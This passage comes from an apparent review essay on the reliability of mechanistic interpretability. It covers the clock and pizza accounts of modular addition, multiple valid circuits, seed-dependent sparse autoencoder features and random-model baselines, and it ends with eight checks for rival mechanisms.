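and then picks the answer c whose angle matches best. This requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which attention can do.

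The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. On a clock face with 12 numbers, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4. The average of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their average lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network only has to find that line, whichever side the average is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

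The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score, or logit:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the average, which is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and 0.5 for 0 and 4. The numbers 5 and 11 lie opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and every answer scores zero. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

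Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed, uniform attention to a standard one that learned its attention. Both were accurate and had circular embeddings, so the researchers needed measurements that differ between the two algorithms. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect on a logit. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The effects of changing each embedding had an average similarity of 99% in the uniform-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

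Their other measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, as it does in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for the uniform-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The uniform-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the standard network reached 100%. After this intervention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the uniform-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%, even though it was the wrong formula for this network. The logits of a network that followed the pizza formula exactly would still have a correlation of 2√2/π, or 0.90, with the clock formula.

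When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from uniform to learned, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern. The task seemed to have two solutions, with the one a network learned depending on this design setting.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group based mainly at McGill University, challenged that conclusion in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argued that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency k narrows the answer down to candidates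 that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the only candidate common to all the groups. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks followed this pattern.

At this level of description, clock and pizza can still be different circuits. A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), argued that standard and uniform-attention networks hardly differ even at the lower level. Its starting point is that a typical neuron in the layer after attention receives approximately

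cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where training sets the phases φ₁ and φ₂. If both equal φ, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

All neurons with this frequency then depend on a and b only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average, so the activity forms a filled disc. If the two phases are instead independent, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb all matter separately, and the activity forms a torus. Neither case gives the clock's summed angle.

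Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both had the disc, including the network that was supposed to be a clock, and in both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within the group of neurons examined. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each of four types and measured the distance between the types' distributions of where neurons were most active. The distance was about 0.03 between the two types with attention, and at least 0.17 between either of them and a type that received the two embeddings side by side and had no attention.

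The side-by-side networks formed a torus. They also had dissimilar gradients and high distance irrelevance, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had taken as typical of the clock. That pattern is therefore poor evidence for a clock, because a solution that nobody had considered in 2023 also produces it.

Still, "the same algorithm" is slightly too strong. In the paper's statistics, networks with learned and uniform attention differed greatly in gradient symmetry, although no measure separated every pair. A few neurons in the networks with learned attention also carried a term that depends on the summed angle, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. The standard networks seem to use mostly the pizza algorithm, with a little of the clock's multiplication.

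### Many explanations for one small network

People have proposed few candidate mechanisms for modular addition because they had to think of each one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

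In the first of two searches, they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's units and connections that can produce the behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each unit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

For example, suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. Every recorded value then fits two readings. The unit computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5.

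The other search started with algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, the researchers looked for units that represented its intermediate steps, and tested them by copying their activity from a run on one input into a run on another. If the match is right, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's does. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this causal test didn't select one explanation.

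The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Similarly, harder tasks made the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues more alike.

A network's weights fix how it responds to any input or intervention, but several parts of the network may each be enough to produce the behaviour. Testing a circuit in isolation therefore shows only that it is sufficient, not that the intact network relies on it.

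### Features that depend on the random seed

In large language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity by adding a few "features" from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature corresponds to one concept the model uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted matched features as shared if their weights were similar enough. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features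 appeared in only one.

The model being explained was the same each time, so these differences came entirely from the autoencoders. Their features overlapped more with longer training or an older design, and less with a larger dictionary. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature may not appear in another run.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and predict its output. Unstable features matter little individually, but together they reflect low-dimensional spaces that do recur, much as different sets of axes can span the same space. A claim about such a space might therefore hold up even when a claim about one of its features does not.

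An analysis can also appear to find a mechanism where none exists. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from networks with random weights, which can't have learned anything.

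One of them is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained autoencoders on the models' activity. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge where in a text the feature was active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the explanations scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. The gap was larger in small models.

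The scores did not reflect a real difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may pass on structure already in the text, and that the autoencoder may describe this structure correctly. In that case the explanation is correct, but its high score is not evidence that the model learned the feature.

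Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activity whose true features were known. They built the activity from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

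Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while the normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The researchers suspect that normal autoencoders also change little from their random start. Learning with so little change is called lazy learning, and it made solutions vary among recurrent networks.

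### Circuits in language models

Researchers usually test whether a circuit explains what a language model does by replacing the signals outside the circuit and checking whether the output stays the same, a property they call faithfulness. Some benchmarks supply models whose circuit is already known. *Tracr* (2023) turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, and *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit. One popular method of searching for circuits did much better on these models than an older method and about as well as another recent one. However, each of these models has only one algorithm to find, far fewer than a language model has.

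Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a standard faithfulness score can be used to identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four search methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, then measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. In 13 to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers.

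The score's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of replacement signal. For a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit. The score misranked 4.4% of the pairs when the replacement signals came from another prompt, and 53.4% when they were zeros. The likely reason is that unusual signals put the rest of the circuit into states it never enters in the intact model, which is also the objection to strong optogenetic stimulation. Restoring some of the normal signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors. However, the researchers also used replaced signals when they counted correct answers, which weakens the test. Matching a model's top answer is also a different goal from matching all its probabilities, so a misranked pair doesn't always mean that the wrong mechanism ranked higher.

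A circuit can also matter for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, from five language models with two to four billion parameters. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing circuits for other tasks. The search method influenced the circuit more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while circuits that a single method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but varied so much between examples that the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

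Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that choose the next step of a short logical proof. Two versions of a model seemed to share a circuit or not depending on whether the researchers compared attention heads or connections, and even on how they broke ties between equally ranked heads. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who penalised overlap between circuits and so found distinct ones that each accounted for the same task in a language model. Qian and Pehlevan used much the same approach to find alternative solutions in recurrent networks.

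An intervention in the same study gave a more encouraging result. Sheng and Fu identified components that a model used for multi-step proofs but not for the single steps. Removing them made the model worse at multi-step proofs but had little effect on the single steps. This result is more specific than a drop in performance alone, which removing almost any important component would cause.

### Eight checks

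These failures are similar enough to the ones in neuroscience that the same precautions should help. The checks below are roughly in the order a researcher would need them.

1. Name the rival mechanisms first. The recordings from monkeys A and F seemed to support one mechanism until Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted two side by side and found that both worked. A success rate or a faithfulness score can't reveal this, because it concerns one candidate at a time. *Position* (2026), which argues that causal claims in interpretability should state their assumptions, puts it as "Validation is not identification."

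2. Confirm that the method could detect each rival. The 2013 analysis of context-dependent choice would have found a turning selection vector in any network of that kind, whatever the mechanism.

3. Find a measurement on which the rivals differ. Pagan and colleagues used the response to a single pulse of sound, because averaged trajectories looked alike under all their mechanisms.

4. Run the method on networks with a known mechanism and on untrained networks. The first would catch errors such as the false line attractors that Qian and colleagues found in feedforward chains. The second shows how high a score can get without any learning, as the comparisons of untrained recurrent networks did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only part of a model or using partly trained versions, which help to show where a result comes from.

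5. Compare several seeds, both for the model and for the analysis. Networks with different starting weights solved Turner and colleagues' timing tasks in different ways. Because all seeds share the biases of the training method, at least one search should also penalise the familiar solution.

6. Test unfamiliar inputs. In one of those timing tasks, only a late pulse exposed the network that was running a countdown.

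7. Predict the size of a new intervention's effect before making it. The strongest evidence from monkey motor cortex was a network's prediction of how activity would recover from electrical stimulation it had never been fitted to. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends fixing numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that fails. It also reports that a common shortcut for estimating the effect of an intervention gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training, so researchers should make the intervention and not rely on an estimate.

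8. Report what stays unexplained, including the settings that failed. Langdon and Engel's small circuit left out most of the variance in the monkeys' activity, and the grid cell networks looked much less convincing once Schaeffer and colleagues had counted the runs without grids.

No single check is decisive. The first two take the least effort and are probably the easiest to neglect, since a researcher who has thought of only one mechanism has no reason to distinguish it from others.

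### The checks applied to modular addition

The work on modular addition contains two claims, and they do not fare equally well.

| Check | Networks with uniform attention use the pizza | Standard networks use the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Clock | Pizza, but at first not the torus |
| Could the method detect them? | Yes, since matching gradients rule out the clock | No, since torus networks can score like clocks |
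| Measurement that differs | Logits depend on a − b, as predicted | First-layer activity forms the pizza's disc |
| Known or untrained networks | A network that simply adds the embeddings also forms the disc | A network built to run the clock would be the natural test |
| Several seeds | Mostly discs | Also mostly discs |
| Unfamiliar inputs | With one circle, errors occur where predicted | With one circle, no dependence on a − b, but an unexpected one on a + b |
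| Size of effects | Formula explains 99% of logit variance with one circle | The formula also predicts no dependence on a + b |
| Left unexplained | Networks without circular embeddings | The same, and the neurons that carry the summed angle |

The claim about the pizza algorithm is well supported. The claim about the clock algorithm rested on measurements that couldn't rule out every alternative, although the original formula and ablation experiments were more careful than much work on larger models. Both claims cover only some networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy had circular embeddings, and they largely left the others for future work.

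Since training can cover all 3,481 pairs of numbers, an unfamiliar input has to be an embedding that represents no number. One test would be to halve the length of a's embedding. In an idealised clock, every product halves, so all the logits halve and the answer stays the same. In the pizza, the average of the two embeddings turns towards b. On the 12-number clock face with a = 1 and b = 3, the average's angle goes from 60 degrees to about 71. Doubling that gives 142 degrees, which is closer to 5 than to 4, so the pizza would answer 5 while the clock would still answer 4.

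A real network has several circles, and any step that rescales the embeddings would weaken the test, but the formulas still give a predicted value for every logit. A standard network that mainly averages and multiplies a little should fall between the two predictions. Measuring where it falls would be more useful than arguing over whether the mixture counts as one algorithm or two, because that depends on how much detail is included in the description of an algorithm.

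### Is an approximate explanation enough?

Some researchers treat an explanation as a tool, which is good if it lets people predict or control the model well enough for their purpose. They think it is a mistake to look for the one true mechanism. Paulo and Belrose describe the features of an autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as a list of what the model truly uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats explanations as simplified models that should answer a stated set of questions.

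Méloux and colleagues give an example of a dispute that can be settled by clarifying what each side wants from an explanation. Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions act through pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the model. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation could still be used to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Both can be right if the first group wants an accurate account of how the model normally works and the second wants to predict and control what it does.

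This is a good argument against always demanding a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions, and the choice between them has no practical consequences. But the rival explanations in this literature usually fit the same existing data while predicting different results for some input or intervention that somebody may care about.

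The purpose therefore determines which disagreements matter. If an engineer only wants to make a model's answers more polite, and pushing its activity in some direction does so reliably, it makes little difference whether the model normally uses that direction. But some researchers have hoped to use a complete list of features to verify that a model will never lie. For that, the explanation must hold on inputs nobody has tried, and it could fail if it misses even one route to lying. Approximate explanations also need checks, which requires stating which inputs they cover and how much error is acceptable.

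### Do the lessons carry over to large models?

Another objection is that small recurrent networks are a poor guide to large language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it may have no fixed points, and the debates about line attractors and selection vectors do not apply directly. A language model must also perform thousands of tasks with the same weights. If harder tasks have fewer solutions, as Cao and Yamins propose, larger models may have less of the ambiguity found in small networks.

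Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations when a network had to learn several logic gates, but many more when the network was larger. A language model is larger and also learns more tasks, so the evidence is mixed on how many explanations it would have. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models might differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear should show why.

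The studies of pretrained models suggest that at least some of it remains. The autoencoder for Llama 3 8B was less reproducible than the one for the much smaller Pythia model, although it also had a larger dictionary. Li and Subramani found that different tasks shared most of their components, which may make a single task's mechanism harder to isolate. These studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, and none measured how often published claims about larger systems are wrong.

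Large language models also cost more to train than task-trained recurrent networks. Almost no one can afford to retrain one ten times to compare seeds, and no one can list all its circuits. But a researcher can rerun the analysis with other seeds, try the method on a model with random weights, and build a small network with a known mechanism of the kind in question. A researcher who has the weights can also make exact interventions. If independently trained models haven't been compared, a claim should be about the particular model examined, not about how language models in general perform the task.
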